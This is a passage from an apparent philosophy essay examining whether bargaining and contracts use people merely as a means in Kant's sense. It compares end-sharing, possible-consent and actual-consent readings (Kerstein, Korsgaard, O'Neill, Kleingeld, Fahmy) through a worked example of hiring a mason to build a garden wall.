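Kant's text does not settle the matter either. In a passage from *The Metaphysics of Morals* that Kleingeld quotes, Kant says that an employer may "make direct use of a person" as a means to his own end "without infringing upon his personality". Kleingeld takes this to permit using someone who has agreed to be used. Patrone holds that nobody uses humanity as a means, even in relations where, according to Kant, people acquire rights to one another that resemble rights to things, as the head of a household does over his servants. The passage fits both readings, because Kant says that the employer uses the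 person but leaves his personality intact.

If Patrone is right, we need to know what the owner of the garden wall is using. He might answer that he uses the mason's labour but not the mason's humanity. *Mises, Kant, and Worker Exploitation*, an essay from the pro-free-market Mises Institute, discusses a similar reply to the late nineteenth-century German philosopher Hermann Cohen. Cohen argued that employers treat workers as commodities, which have a price but no dignity. According to the economist Ludwig von Mises, Cohen thought that a property owner who gets control over an isolated action "becomes in fact the owner of the person". The essay grants that workers sell their labour services but denies that this makes them commodities, because an employer needs the worker's consent to the contract and cannot do anything to him beyond what he has agreed to.

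Cohen moves too quickly from the action to the person. An owner who directs a mason's work for a week does not own the mason's evenings or opinions. But the houseowner's answer is also too quick, because a mason exercises his humanity, in Kant's sense, all day. He makes building the wall his end, judges how deep the footings should go, and turns up because he said he would. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Kerstein holds that one uses a person by using her capacities. Kleingeld reports a similar claim from Kant, that someone who uses a part of another person's body uses the person. It would be strange if using a man's hands counted as using him but relying on his judgement and his word did not.

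If relying on the mason's judgement and his word is using his humanity as a means, the strict reading would forbid the owner to hire him, although Kant uses the hiring of a mason as an example of permissible use. If it is not, the strict reading permits the same contract as the usual one and only describes it differently. Either way, the lying borrower also depends on the lender's capacity to set ends, since he needs the lender to decide to lend the money, but unlike the owner, he gets that decision by lying.

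## Whether the other party can share the end or could consent

In the lying promise, the lender can neither agree to the borrower's conduct nor "contain" its end. Kahn treats these as separate conditions in *Consent and the Mere Means Principle*, and one can be met without the other. For example, a model can agree to pose for a soap advertisement without aiming to sell soap.

On the end-sharing reading, the borrower uses the lender merely as a means if the lender cannot share the end for which the borrower uses him. Kerstein developed this reading partly from the work of Allen Wood. His Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry says that two people share an end if both are trying, or have chosen to try, to bring it about. The relevant end must be keeping the lender's money for good, not the borrower's ultimate goal, because that goal could be one the lender would gladly support, such as cancer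 research.

### Three senses of "cannot"

The Kant scholar Thomas Hill takes the impossibility to be logical. A person who makes a loan, as opposed to a gift, believes that he will get his money back. If the lender wanted the borrower to keep the money for good, he would not be making a loan. An honest sale involves no such conflict. The mason can aim for the owner to get a wall for 3,000, since that is what he has agreed to bring about.

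Kerstein objects that very little is logically impossible. He imagines a loiterer who points a gun at a passer-by and demands $100. She was already planning to give this very man $100, but does not recognise him. However unlikely this is, she shares his end, so on Hill's reading he might not be using her merely as a means. Kerstein also imagines a lender who expects repayment but secretly hopes that the borrower will default and ruin her own reputation. In a 2016 reply to Kerstein, Lina Papadaki says that such a person isn't really making a loan, because a lender must want and hope for repayment as well as expect it.

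Papadaki's claim that lending includes wanting repayment seems wrong. A pawnbroker who hopes his customer will never come back for the watch has still lent him money. The claim also has an awkward consequence for trade. If lending includes wanting repayment, then haggling presumably includes wanting the better price, and a seller who haggles logically cannot share the buyer's end of paying less.

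Korsgaard (1986) understands the impossibility differently in *The Right to Lie*. The lender cannot share the borrower's end because the borrower's conduct prevents him from choosing whether to contribute to it. He thinks he is helping the borrower have the money for a while, when in fact the borrower will keep it. The lender might not have minded, but for Korsgaard this makes no difference, because he never had the chance to choose. Her reading also covers the passer-by, who wanted the loiterer to have $100 but did not get to decide whether to give it to him.

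Kerstein's counterexample is a group of young men on their first hike in the Rocky Mountains. It is late afternoon, they are out of water, and they are unsure of the way down. They follow a hiker whom they earlier saw parking his car in the area below. Because they are embarrassed to need his help, they keep out of sight, so he never gets to choose whether to guide them. It is hard to believe that they wrong him. Papadaki suggests adding that the person must have a *right* not to be prevented from making the choice. The hiker probably has no right to decide who walks down the mountain behind him, whereas the lender has a right not to be tricked out of his money.

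This gives the intuitive answer in both cases, but it means we need a theory of rights before we can apply the formula, which Kant offers as a source of duties. The addition would also leave open the main question about bargaining. If the owner of the garden wall keeps quiet about how much he would pay, he prevents the mason from taking that into account when choosing. Whether he uses the mason merely as a means would then depend on whether the mason has a right to know.

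On a third interpretation, which Kerstein reconstructs from the *Groundwork*, the lender cannot share the borrower's end because doing so would be irrational. Kant holds that anyone who wills an end must either will the necessary means in his power or give up the end. A man violates this principle if he intends to buy a house now and also to give his niece the money he needs for the deposit. On this interpretation, you cannot share my end if you have an end that you could not rationally pursue alongside mine and would not give up even if you knew what my success would involve. The lender wants to pay his rent and buy groceries, and he would not give that up to let the borrower keep his money.

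This version gives the right verdict on most muggings. It also prohibits a surgeon from taking a healthy patient's heart and lungs if the patient is determined to attend his daughter's wedding. But the verdict depends on the patient's own ends. Kleingeld points out that a radical altruist could share the end of saving the greater number. A surgeon who operated on him without asking would then avoid violating the prohibition by luck. The lost hikers do not violate it, because the man they follow could share their end of getting down safely. Nor does the passer-by who resuscitates the unconscious jogger, because the jogger could share that end.

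Competition is harder to accommodate. Kerstein (2009), in *Treating Others Merely as Means*, considers two tennis rivals, each trying to defeat the other to finish first. Each uses the other, since neither can win without an opponent. Neither can rationally aim for the other to finish first while trying to finish first himself, and neither would stop trying even if he learned that the other was likely to succeed. By the test of whether the other can share the end, each therefore uses the other merely as a means, even if both play fairly. Few people will accept that conclusion. A buyer and seller haggling over a price are in much the same position.

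### The price of the wall

Suppose the owner, who would pay at most 3,600, bargains harder and gets the wall for 2,450, just above the mason's minimum of 2,400. The mason gains 50 over his minimum, and the owner gains 1,150.

If the owner's end is to get a wall for 2,450, the mason can share it, because he would rather build the wall at that price than lose the job. But suppose we describe the owner's end as paying 2,450 when he would have paid 3,500. The mason cannot rationally pursue that end together with his own, which is to get as much as he can. He would have held out for more if he had known the owner would pay 3,500. If the owner set out to keep the price far below his limit, both descriptions fit what he has in mind.

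Nobody can aim at the second half of the longer description, because the owner's willingness to pay 3,500 is already a fact, not something he is trying to bring about. But we can restate his end as paying as little as the mason will take. The mason wants to be paid as much as the owner will give, so he cannot share that end either.

The problem arises even without hard bargaining. At 3,000, the owner still pays 600 less than he was willing to pay, and the mason would have liked that 600. If the price is *p*, the owner gains 3,600 − *p* and the mason gains *p* − 2,400. The two gains always add up to 1,200, so a change in the price can help one man only at the other's expense. At any price from 2,400 to 3,600, at least one of them gets something that the other was trying to get for himself. If we describe their ends this fully, every sale uses someone merely as a means unless the most the buyer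 would pay equals the least the seller would accept.

Kerstein considers only *proximate* ends, meaning what a person aims to bring about directly by using someone. If a woman uses another person to improve her violin playing so that she can earn a living in an orchestra and put her sisters through college, only the improvement in her playing is a proximate end. This restriction usefully excludes the holiday on which the owner plans to spend his savings, but not the low price, which he gets from the mason in the same agreement as the wall.

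Describing proximate ends as sparely as possible would reduce the owner's end to getting a wall, but it would also reduce the lying borrower's end to getting some money today. The lender fully shares that end, since the failure to repay comes later. If we describe enough of the borrower's plan to condemn him, it is hard to see why we should leave out the owner's plan to pay as little as he can.

A better solution is to look at the terms on which the parties agree. Kant says that other people must be able to contain in themselves the end of "the very same action" (4:430), and in a contract the parties' shared action is an exchange on certain terms. Kleingeld similarly says that in an honest loan the lender adopts the borrower's end of using the money temporarily. The lying borrower offers terms that include repayment while pursuing an end that excludes it. The owner who pays 2,450 is pursuing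 the exchange he and the mason agreed on. The most he would have paid is not one of the terms, and the mason does not think it is.

On this version of the end-sharing reading, neither the sale at 3,000 nor the sale at 2,450 uses anyone merely as a means, but the false loan still does. The version is little help outside contracts, though. The lost hikers have no terms with the man they follow. A mugger does offer terms, the victim's money in return for her safety, and he may keep them. To distinguish him from a trader, we have to add that the victim had no real choice, which is already a point about consent. The version also fails to rule out lies that leave the terms intact. If the owner falsely says that 2,450 is all he has, he still pays what he agreed to pay, but he got the price by deceiving the mason.

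### Consenting to the act

Korsgaard's other test is whether the other person could agree to what you are doing. She holds that nobody can agree to something without knowing what is going on and having some power over it. So if what you are trying to do would be impossible if the other person knew about it and could stop you, that person cannot consent to it.

Suppose the lender sees through the false promise but hands over the money anyway. If he tells the borrower to forget the nonsense and take the money, the money is a handout. If he says nothing, he is only pretending to accept the promise. Either way, Korsgaard argues, he does not accept a false promise. Kahn, using the example of a lying promise to repay 20 dollars, observes that the lender can consent to giving the money but not to the deceit, because it would not be deceit if both parties had arranged it. By contrast, the mason can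 know that the owner wants the garden wall as cheaply as possible, be free to walk away, and still sell it to him for 2,450.

Korsgaard's test permits the owner to keep his limit secret, though this is less obvious. She rejects any act that depends for its "nature and efficacy" on another person's ignorance, and the owner might not get his price if the mason knew that he would pay more. But a sale at 2,450 would still be a sale if the mason knew. Korsgaard also allows, in a note, that a person can agree to remain uninformed, although not to be deceived. People who haggle generally know that neither will reveal his limit, and each accepts the other's silence because he wants to keep his own limit secret. Her test does forbid the owner to lie about his limit, because the claim that he had only 2,450 to spend could not deceive the mason if the mason knew that he had 3,500.

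Her remark about jokes suggests an exception. She says we are not deceived in contexts where people usually say false things. In a market where every buyer starts by claiming to be nearly penniless, the claim may deceive nobody, but a false statement about one's budget in a negotiation over a garden wall probably deceives the other party.

Korsgaard's ideal of human relations is more demanding than this test. If you need someone's contribution, she writes, "you must put the facts before her" and ask for it. Our everyday temptations, she says, include withholding something, or even placing a certain emphasis, to get the reaction we want. Few negotiations would meet that standard, but not every departure from it is equivalent to the lying promise. The mason knows that the owner is trying to persuade him and can discount what he hears, while the lender doesn't know that he is giving his money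 away.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill also explains consent through the possibility of refusal. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents her view, a person can consent to being used only if he could prevent it by withholding his agreement. A repairman who tricks a customer into authorising expensive work on her refrigerator gives her no such chance, because she doesn't know he is lying. Neither does a mugger, who will take his victim's wallet whatever she says. The mason can prevent the owner from using his labour by refusing the job, so the honest sale meets the condition.

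The unconscious jogger cannot refuse resuscitation, so the passer-by, if he uses her, seems to use her merely as a means. To avoid this result, we might require that the agent himself has made the other person unable to consent. But Kerstein points out that someone who sexually assaults a person whom somebody else has drugged would then not count as using the victim merely as a means. Some harmless deceptions would still count. Suppose you lie to your sister-in-law about your plans so that she will help keep your wife's birthday party a surprise. You have made it impossible for her to consent, although she would happily share your end.

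Kleingeld makes the opposite objection to Korsgaard's test, that it permits too much. A healthy man could agree to let a surgeon kill him and use his organs to save five people. Nothing in the nature of the act makes his consent impossible, so a surgeon who never asks him would pass the test. The objection works if the act is described simply as taking a man's organs to save five others, but not if it is described as taking them by force, since, in Korsgaard's words, "You cannot wrest from me what I freely give to you". The verdict again depends on how much the description includes. This matters less in an honest sale, because the mason could agree to the sale even under the fuller description, in which the owner buys the wall for 2,450 without revealing his own limit.

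A trader cannot always know whether the other party is free to refuse. Kahn discusses an example of Kerstein's in which a passenger hires a taxi without knowing that someone has hypnotised the driver into believing that he can't turn down a request. If the test is whether this particular driver can refuse, the passenger uses him merely as a means. Kahn replies that Korsgaard and O'Neill are concerned with the passenger's way of acting, to which a driver could ordinarily consent. This reading seems fairer to the passenger, although the driver's agreement still doesn't count as valid consent.

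### Consenting to the principle

In *Constructions of Reason* (1989), O'Neill asks whether the other person could agree to the agent's maxim, and Hill defends a similar view. O'Neill holds that using someone merely as a means is acting on a maxim that the other person could not also adopt, which she equates with acting on a maxim that one could not will as a universal law. Kerstein leaves maxims out of his discussions of possible consent because it is notoriously difficult to specify what Kant means by a maxim, as the notes to his *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry explain.

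Maxims are nevertheless well suited to competition. A tennis player cannot share his rival's end of coming first, but he can adopt her principle of trying to win within the rules. The mason can adopt the principle of buying for as little as the seller will take, and he follows its counterpart whenever he charges as much as a customer will pay. Buyers can still look for low prices when everyone knows that all buyers do so, but a borrower's false promise would not work if everyone knew that all borrowers made such promises. Lying about the most one will pay is closer to the false promise, because if buyers always did it, sellers would stop believing them.

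Kleingeld objects that O'Neill's condition covers too many people. A drowning man cannot agree to a stranger's maxim of never helping anyone, but the stranger who walks past is not using him. Restricting the condition to people whom the agent uses could meet this objection, but another of her examples is harder to answer. A job applicant may endorse an employer's maxim of offering fair terms and still prefer to work elsewhere. His approval of the maxim does not entitle the employer to put him to work. Similarly, the mason may accept the way the owner bargains and still not want to build his wall. Defenders of the actual-consent reading conclude that the mason must agree to the particular job.

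In Parfit's version, the test is what people could *rationally* consent to. A person can rationally consent to being used if he would have sufficient reasons to agree, knowing the relevant facts and having the power to decide whether we use him. These reasons need not concern his own interests. Parfit imagines a man standing on a trapdoor above a railway, where a train is about to kill five people. If the man fell, he would trigger the train's automatic brake, but the train would kill him. He has sufficient reasons to refuse, but perhaps also sufficient reasons to agree, because his death would save five lives.

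This makes the verdict on the false loan depend on what the money is for. If the lender is rich and the borrower will spend the money on saving several lives, the lender could rationally consent to losing it. The borrower would then not be using the lender merely as a means, even though he lied to get the money. Kleingeld and Kahn object that Kant never reasons this way. Kleingeld adds that Kant condemns theft unconditionally, whatever the victim could rationally agree to.

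In the hard bargain, the mason has a good reason to accept 2,450 if he would otherwise lose the job. His reasons are much weaker if the owner would respond to a refusal by offering 3,500, because the 1,050 he gives up stays with the owner. Even when he has sufficient reasons to build the wall, he may also have sufficient reasons to stay at home, and it would be strange if the owner could set him to work whichever he chose.

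Papadaki proposes a narrower test of rational consent, which Kahn quotes. You do not use someone merely as a means if she could not refuse consent without giving up the end of respecting humanity, which reason requires her to have. This may help with the jogger, since resuscitating her preserves the humanity in her own person. It cannot explain why an ordinary sale is innocent, because a mason who turns down a job does not give up respecting humanity. Kahn objects that the test is circular. We were supposed to learn from the formula what respecting humanity requires, but we must already know that to apply the test.

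### Combining the two tests

Kerstein's proposal in *Treating Others Merely as Means* combines end-sharing with possible consent. Roughly, an agent uses someone merely as a means if it is reasonable for her to believe that he can neither consent to the use nor share her proximate end. Kerstein intends this as a Kantian condition, though not necessarily one Kant would endorse.

The combined test deals well with the cases that caused trouble for each test alone. The tennis player cannot share his rival's end, but he could have stayed out of the tournament. The jogger cannot consent, but she can share the end of staying alive, and the man the hikers follow can share their end of getting down safely. The lender and the victim of the mugging can neither consent nor share the end. Kerstein makes an exception for self-defence, as when a woman escapes from two muggers by pushing one into the other.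 The mugger she pushes cannot consent or share her end, but only because he is himself using her merely as a means.

Because the mason can refuse the job, the combined condition never rules out the honest sale, whether the price is 3,000 or 2,450 and however we describe the owner's end. The description does matter if the owner lies about his budget. The mason cannot consent to the lie, so the verdict depends on whether he can share the owner's end. He can if the end is to get a wall for 2,450, but not if it is to pay as little as possible. Korsgaard's test gives a clearer answer here, since it forbids the lie however we describe the end.

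So tests of consent to an act or a principle allow ordinary contracts and don't rule out a price just for being low. The end-sharing reading can rule out hard bargaining only if we describe the parties' ends in a way that also rules out the sale at 3,000. A critic who thinks 2,450 is an unfair price therefore needs a reason other than that the mason could not share the owner's end.

Clearing hard bargains because the other party could refuse creates a problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rich man who offers to pay for a poor mother's children to attend excellent schools if she will serve as his personal slave. She understands the offer and can turn it down, so the combined condition does not count him as using her merely as a means. Kerstein can still say that he does, since the condition is only *sufficient* for such use, but Kerstein needs a different reason.

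## Actual consent as the condition of permissible use

The simplest explanation of why the owner may use the mason to get a garden wall is that the mason agreed to build it. On what Kleingeld calls the bare actual consent account, you use someone merely as a means if and only if you use him without his actually consenting to serve your end in that way. This account distinguishes the honest sale from the lying promise, because the lender never agreed to what the borrower is doing.

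But people often say yes because someone has lied to them or put pressure on them. Kleingeld thinks a defender of the account can answer this objection, at least in principle, by counting only genuine consent and spelling out what makes consent genuine. That is a large task in commerce, because people make most bargains under some pressure and without all the information they would like.

Her other objection is harder to meet. She imagines a dictator who is exterminating an ethnic group and selects some of its members for dangerous medical experiments that should benefit the rest of humanity. One of them is a utilitarian so devoted to the general good that he genuinely consents. The dictator had assumed that nobody would, and she laughs when she hears of it. On the bare account, she uses every victim except him merely as a means. That is hard to believe, since she treats him exactly as she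 treats the others and for the same reason.

Something similar can happen in trade. Suppose a publisher charges everyone on a mailing list for a magazine that only one of them has ordered. That reader happened to post the order that morning, but the publisher has not seen it and would have charged the reader without it. It would be odd to say the publisher treats this reader properly.

### Kleingeld's condition

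Kleingeld's own account therefore concerns the user's reasoning as well as the other person's consent. She proposes that you use another person merely as a means if and only if you use him for your ends without making this use conditional, as a matter of moral principle, on his consent. By consent she means genuine, actual consent to serving your end in that particular way. Whether you use him at all depends on the part he plays in your reasoning.

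The owner makes his use of the mason *conditional* on the mason's consent if he would let a refusal stop him. If the mason turns the job down, the owner must find another mason, postpone the wall or do without it. Kleingeld bases this condition on 4:436, where Kant writes that a rational being must serve in every maxim as the "limiting condition" of our other ends. Kant's own examples of good maxims don't mention anyone's consent, so she takes the condition to be a general constraint on how we reason, which we need not state each time. An owner can hire a mason without thinking about consent, provided that he would accept a refusal.

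The words "as a matter of moral principle" exclude people who would accept a refusal for some other reason. Suppose the dictator decides to use only volunteers because she finds it funny. She now uses nobody without consent, but she would pick the people who protested most loudly if her taste changed. Kleingeld also mentions a slave-owner who lets his slaves rest during the hottest part of the day. They want the rest, but he still uses them merely as means because the decision is entirely his.

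Consent is *genuine* only if the person is competent and mature enough to give it and nobody has deceived or manipulated him. He must also know what end he will serve, how he will serve it, and what this will demand of him. Kleingeld does not give a complete list of conditions, but she insists that the consent be *actual*, even when the person ought to give it. Someone who tricks an egoist into contributing to a good cause uses him merely as a means, even though the egoist had a duty to help.

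In a 2024 reply to critics, Kleingeld connects the condition with Kant's idea of freedom as independence from the arbitrary choice of others (6:237), which Kant contrasts with slavery. I may use a thing I own however I like, but whether I may use you depends partly on your consent. Kant did not apply this idea consistently. Kleingeld notes that he defended the enslavement of indigenous Americans and sub-Saharan Africans while writing the *Groundwork*, and she thinks he gave up his racial hierarchy only in the mid-1790s.

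### Kant on loans and servants

Kleingeld's evidence from the *Groundwork* depends on the order of two remarks. Kant first says that the borrower uses the lender without the lender "containing in himself the end", and only then that the lender "cannot possibly" agree. Many commentators take the later remark as the test for whether someone is used merely as a means, but Kleingeld takes it as an explanation of the earlier one. On her reading, the lender does not consent because the borrower has hidden from him what there is to consent to. This is a natural reading, but Kant may instead be explaining why the lack of consent matters.

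Kant's later texts are clearer that actual consent is required. In *The Metaphysics of Morals*, a loan requires both parties to declare their wills simultaneously, and without the lender's consent the borrower has misappropriated the money. An employer may direct a servant only while a contract between them lasts, and the servant can end it. Kant's lecture remark that the servant "must also will it" fits these passages well, but a test of what a servant could rationally agree to does not, since they concern what he has actually agreed to.

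It is more doubtful that Kant thought actual consent was *enough*. Kahn argues in *Consent and the Mere Means Principle* that he did not, because Kant held that unmarried people who have sex use each other merely as means, even if both consent. Kahn does not defend this view of sex, but uses it as evidence of what Kant thought about consent. Kleingeld agrees that Kant limits what people may consent to, but her definition does not obviously condemn an unmarried couple who respect each other's refusals on principle.

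Fahmy (2022), in *Never Merely as a Means*, suspects that commentators have read too much into the lying promise, which is one of Kant's examples. Consent matters in that example because people can give others permission to use their money, but it need not matter in the same way everywhere. The texts are good evidence that Kant required actual consent before one person used another's labour or money, which is the important case for ordinary contracts.

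The remarks about servants also bear on what the other person must consent to. An employer needs a man's consent to the particular job, not just his approval of her fair terms, even after he has started work. If she hired him to keep the books and then tells him to paint the office, he has not agreed to that job, even if her policy towards her staff is as fair as ever.

Kleingeld makes a similar distinction in her response to a medical case from Kerstein. A doctor believes that only an experimental treatment can save an unconscious patient, so she uses him in a study. Kleingeld thinks the doctor may presume his consent to the treatment, but not to being in the study. Researchers should ask him as soon as they can and leave out his data if he refuses.

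Presumed consent is not actual consent, so Kleingeld seems to have relaxed her condition for people who cannot answer. This matters little in trade, where the parties can nearly always ask for consent. It matters more whether consent to a general policy counts as consent to each application of it, a question she leaves open in the 2020 article. A mason who works by the week does not agree separately to every instruction, and it is hard to see how anyone could employ him if he had to.

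### Mistakes, convenience and outward acts

In 2024, Kleingeld replied to comments by Claudia Blöser, Irina Schumski and Oliver Sensen, published in the same journal. Schumski asks whether it is enough that the user *believes* he has the other person's consent. Kleingeld says it is, unless he is to blame for being mistaken. She imagines a careful medical researcher who obtains consent from all her subjects but one, whose identical twin impersonates her and consents in her place. The researcher does not use this subject merely as a means. A careless colleague who goes ahead believing that her subjects have not consented does use them merely as means, even if they have in fact given their consent to someone who kept the records from her.

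In Schumski's case, a man has sex with a woman believing that she consents, although he should see from her discomfort that she does not. Kleingeld holds that he uses her merely as a means, because he was responsible for obtaining genuine consent and his false belief results from his failure to do so.

The reasoning of the 2024 reply seems to change a verdict that Kahn attributes to her. He says that on her account, the hypnotised taxi driver's unsuspecting passenger uses the driver merely as a means, because the driver's consent is spurious. But the passenger is no more to blame than the careful researcher, so by that reasoning the passenger does not use the driver merely as a means.

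The driver and the research subject may still have a complaint, since someone has used them without their genuine consent. Similarly, a man who buys a stolen bicycle in good faith has not used its owner merely as a means, but he may well have to give it back. The owner's claim must therefore rest on something other than the buyer's reasoning.

Blöser objects that a person can consent to being used merely as a means, so including consent in one's maxim is not enough to make the use permissible. In her version of the example, a genocidal dictator takes only volunteers, confident that she will find enough utilitarians. Kleingeld replies that this dictator wants to avoid resistance and has no moral principle about consent, and that she would not be a genocidal dictator if she properly valued human beings as ends.

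That answers the dictator case but does not fully answer the objection. A researcher who has nothing to do with genocide might run a lethal experiment on volunteers and, on principle, send home anyone who hesitated. The researcher seems to violate nothing in Kleingeld's definition, unless such consent can never be genuine. Kleingeld would say that the researcher acts wrongly by asking for consent that the subjects ought not to give, but that is different from using them merely as means.

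Blöser prefers a test of rational consent. Kleingeld objects that it would permit some thefts. For example, a rich miser has a duty to help people in need, so he could rationally consent to our taking his money for them, no matter how strongly he actually objects.

Sensen thinks that the formula of humanity concerns outward conduct, and that people's maxims matter mainly among friends, family and close associates. He gives the example of a mine whose chemical runoff poisons a neighbour's well. Kleingeld replies that we cannot tell from the harm alone whether the mine owner used the neighbour. The owner used her merely as a means if he deliberately chose her property as a convenient place to dump his chemicals without asking her, but if he was negligent, he wronged her without using her.

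Schumski worries that if the prohibition governs maxims, it may not assess acts at all. Kleingeld's answer, which she calls somewhat tentative, starts with acts that a person can perform *only* by using someone merely as a means, such as stealing or taking organs from a healthy person who suspects nothing. These acts are against duty, whether the surgeon wants to save five lives or to make money. Charging a child the regular price is different, because a shopkeeper can do it from honesty. Kleingeld holds that if he does it only for profit, his act accords with duty but his maxim is impermissible.

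### The merely prudent trader

Suppose a grocer takes customers' money only with their consent, but his sole reason is that the law punishes theft. He would rob them if the police went on strike. He makes his use of them conditional on their consent, but not as a matter of moral principle, so on Kleingeld's account he uses every customer merely as a means. Since Kant's prohibition has no exceptions, every sale in the shop then seems wrong, even the sale of a fresh loaf at the marked price.

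This would not revive the argument against exchange as such. That argument started from the fact that each party deals with the other to get what he wants, which is as true of an honest grocer as of the prudent one. But an honest grocer who opened his shop purely for the money does not use his customers merely as means if he would respect their refusals even when he could rob them safely. The puzzle would remain for prudent traders, and nobody knows how many traders are like that.

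Kleingeld's discussion of another case contains a reply. She returns to the man who roams the parks reviving joggers to become famous, and describes him as a variation on Parfit's coffee-buying gangster. He uses the jogger merely as a means to his own glory, and would leave her by the side of the road if saving her did nothing for his reputation. Yet reviving her is not wrong. Like Kant's merchant, he does what duty requires but acts on a maxim he ought not to have. The same distinction applies to the grocer. He may sell the loaf and need not close his shop, but he ought to adopt the principle of not stealing from his customers, whether or not anyone would punish theft.

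The two cases are not quite parallel, because morality may require the man to revive the jogger, whereas the grocer has no general duty to sell a customer a loaf. Kleingeld's later remarks about outward acts fill this gap. An honest grocer can sell a loaf to a willing customer without using her merely as a means, but no one can steal her purse without using her that way.

It is harder to say what belongs to the act. A lying promise can look just like an honest one, since the borrower says the same words and the lender hands over the same money. Only the borrower's intention makes the promise a lie. If Kleingeld counts this intention as part of the act, she needs a reason for excluding the grocer's readiness to steal.

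The best reason is probably the terms on which the parties agreed, which also separated the lying promise from the hard bargain. Repayment is a term of the loan, but what the grocer would do during a police strike is not a term of the sale. If his customer found out what he would do, she would have good reason to shop elsewhere, but no reason to ask for her money back.

This brings Kleingeld close to Parfit's verdict on the gangster's coffee. She goes further in holding that the man who seeks fame violates a duty of respect by using the jogger. It is harder to believe that the grocer wrongs his customer in this way. A slave-owner who lets his slaves rest can change his mind at any time, and they can do nothing about it. The law protects the customer's purse, so she does not depend on the grocer's good will to keep it. If Kant's main concern is that nobody should be at another person's mercy,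 as Kleingeld suggests, the grocer's bad principle is a fault in him but does not make his customer less free.

### Starting from duties or rights

Fahmy thinks that Kleingeld and others have given consent too large a role. In an example she borrows from Japa Pallikkathayil, you look out of the window before going out to see whether people in the street are wearing coats. They help you decide what to wear, and you do nothing wrong, even though you don't make this conditional on their consent. Traders do the same constantly. A baker, for example, counts the people queuing at a rival's shop before deciding how much bread to bake. Kleingeld could say that the baker uses only information about these people, but on her definition he uses the people themselves if they serve his ends in his reasoning, as they seem to.

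Fahmy also describes a thief who takes a shopping bag from an unlocked car. For Kant, the thief uses the bag's owner merely as a means, even though the owner plays no part in the thief's reasoning. Kleingeld replies that a person's property is so closely related to him that someone who uses his bag uses him. If so, we have to know who owns the bag before we can tell whether the thief has used anybody.

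On Fahmy's account, you use someone merely as a means if and only if you use him as a means and this use violates a duty you owe him. Some of these duties are what the legal theorist Victor Tadros calls consent-sensitive, meaning that the other person can release you from them by consenting. A surgeon has a duty not to cut you open, but you can give her permission. Fahmy argues that consent cannot lift certain other duties, such as the duty of respect. The baker presumably has no duty to avoid counting people in a queue, so he does not use them merely as means. The prudent grocer also seems not to use his customer merely as a means, as long as he gives her everything he owes her.

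Fahmy's account handles the magazine publisher less well. If the reader's order releases him from the duty not to charge her, he violates no duty, even though he has not seen the order and would have charged her without it. Fahmy could reply that consent releases someone from a duty only once he learns of it. But the dictator did learn of the utilitarian's consent, and carried on as she would have without it. To condemn her, Fahmy has to say that the utilitarian's consent could not make such an experiment permissible.

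According to Fahmy, Paul Formosa held in 2014 that anyone who uses another person needs that person's actual consent unless one of three exceptions applies. One exception covers cases where the other person rationally must share the end because of a perfect duty to himself or a legitimate political decision. So a passer-by may resuscitate the unconscious jogger, who has a duty to preserve her own rational capacities. Fahmy objects that a doctor could then force life-saving treatment on a conscious patient who refuses it. This exception rarely matters in trade. The mason has no duty to himself to build anybody's wall, so the owner needs his consent, although a tax collector acting under a legitimate law may not need the taxpayer's.

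Pallikkathayil's definition of using someone merely as a means includes any violation of that person's rights. According to Fahmy, Pallikkathayil also holds that what rights people have depends on actual political decisions. So if a shop refuses to take back a faulty kettle, we may need to know the local law on refunds before we can say whether the shopkeeper has used the customer merely as a means.

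A natural objection is that these philosophers assume an answer about contracts instead of supplying one. Under Fahmy's definition, traders may do to each other whatever violates no duty. She accepts that we must know some of our duties before we can apply the definition, and compares the case to coercion. If one person threatened another, who then felt that she had no choice, we cannot tell whether he coerced her *wrongfully* until we know what he owed her.

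Fahmy thinks we can derive the duties from the other half of Kant's formula, the demand to always use humanity as an end. She asks whether some conduct would damage a person's capacity for morality, or deny that he is above mere things and equal to everyone else. This test yields duties not to kill or degrade people, but it is much less clear what it implies about failing to pay a builder's bill.

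Kleingeld faces this problem too, because she needs to know when consent is genuine. Suppose the mason says either "Pay me 3,000 or I won't build your wall" or "Pay me 3,000 or I'll knock down the wall you have." Both put pressure on the owner, but only the second invalidates his consent. The obvious explanation is that the owner has a right to keep his wall but no right to the mason's labour.

However, Enoch (2024) warns in *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion* that judging coercion by what people already have a right to risks treating consent as coerced whenever an injustice helped to cause it. A mason might take a job only because his last customer cheated him, but it would be strange if this invalidated his agreement with a new customer who had nothing to do with the cheating.

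The complaint is weaker in the case of the lying promise. Fahmy can say that the promise is wrong because the lender owns the money and the borrower takes it without his valid consent. She can say that the honest sale is permissible because the mason has a right to decide who uses his labour and gives the owner permission. Both explanations assume that people have rights over their property and their own bodies, but neither assumes that agreements are binding.

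Suppose, though, that the borrower intends to repay when he takes the money but decides a month later to keep it. The lender's consent was genuine, and the borrower respected it on principle at the time. Fahmy can say that the borrower now violates a duty to repay, but he has this duty only because he promised, and she does not explain how a promise creates it.

Kleingeld's condition leaves a similar gap. She notes that a servant may withdraw his consent and end the contract. If the mason takes 3,000 in advance and changes his mind before laying a brick, the owner would be using him merely as a means by forcing him to work. But the consent requirement does not determine whether the mason must return the 3,000, or whether he also owes the owner something for breaking his word.

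## How Kant's legal philosophy makes contract possible

In the Doctrine of Right, the part of *The Metaphysics of Morals* that deals with enforceable duties, Kant explains how an agreement creates a right (§§18–21, 6:271–276). He considers the agreement from the perspective of the person who receives a promise. Suppose a mason agrees on Saturday to start building a homeowner's garden wall on Monday. The agreement gives the homeowner a claim on what the mason does on Monday, but the mason will still be free that day and could choose not to work. Kant has to explain how the homeowner can have a right to what another person will choose to do without owning that person.

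The innate right to freedom protects everyone from the arbitrary choice of others, but, as *Intelligible possession of objects of choice* (2011) points out, it gives nobody a right to things outside himself. It protects a mason from a garden owner who would drag him to the garden, but it gives the owner no claim to his work. Nor can the owner buy the mason, because the mason does not own himself as he owns his trowel and so cannot sell himself. In W. Hastie's 1887 translation, *The Philosophy of Law*, Kant writes that a man can be his own master but not his own proprietor, because he "is responsible to Humanity in his own person".

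Kant thinks the owner can have the mason's choice to perform an act. He calls anything outside a person that could be his an "external object of choice." B. Sharon Byrd and Joachim Hruschka (2012), in *Contract law I. Why must I keep my promise?*, list three kinds: physical things, such as a horse or a field; another person's choice to perform an act, which is what a contract concerns; and another person in a certain relation to me, such as a spouse or child. It is not obvious how a choice can belong to someone other than the person who makes it.

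### From offer to acceptance

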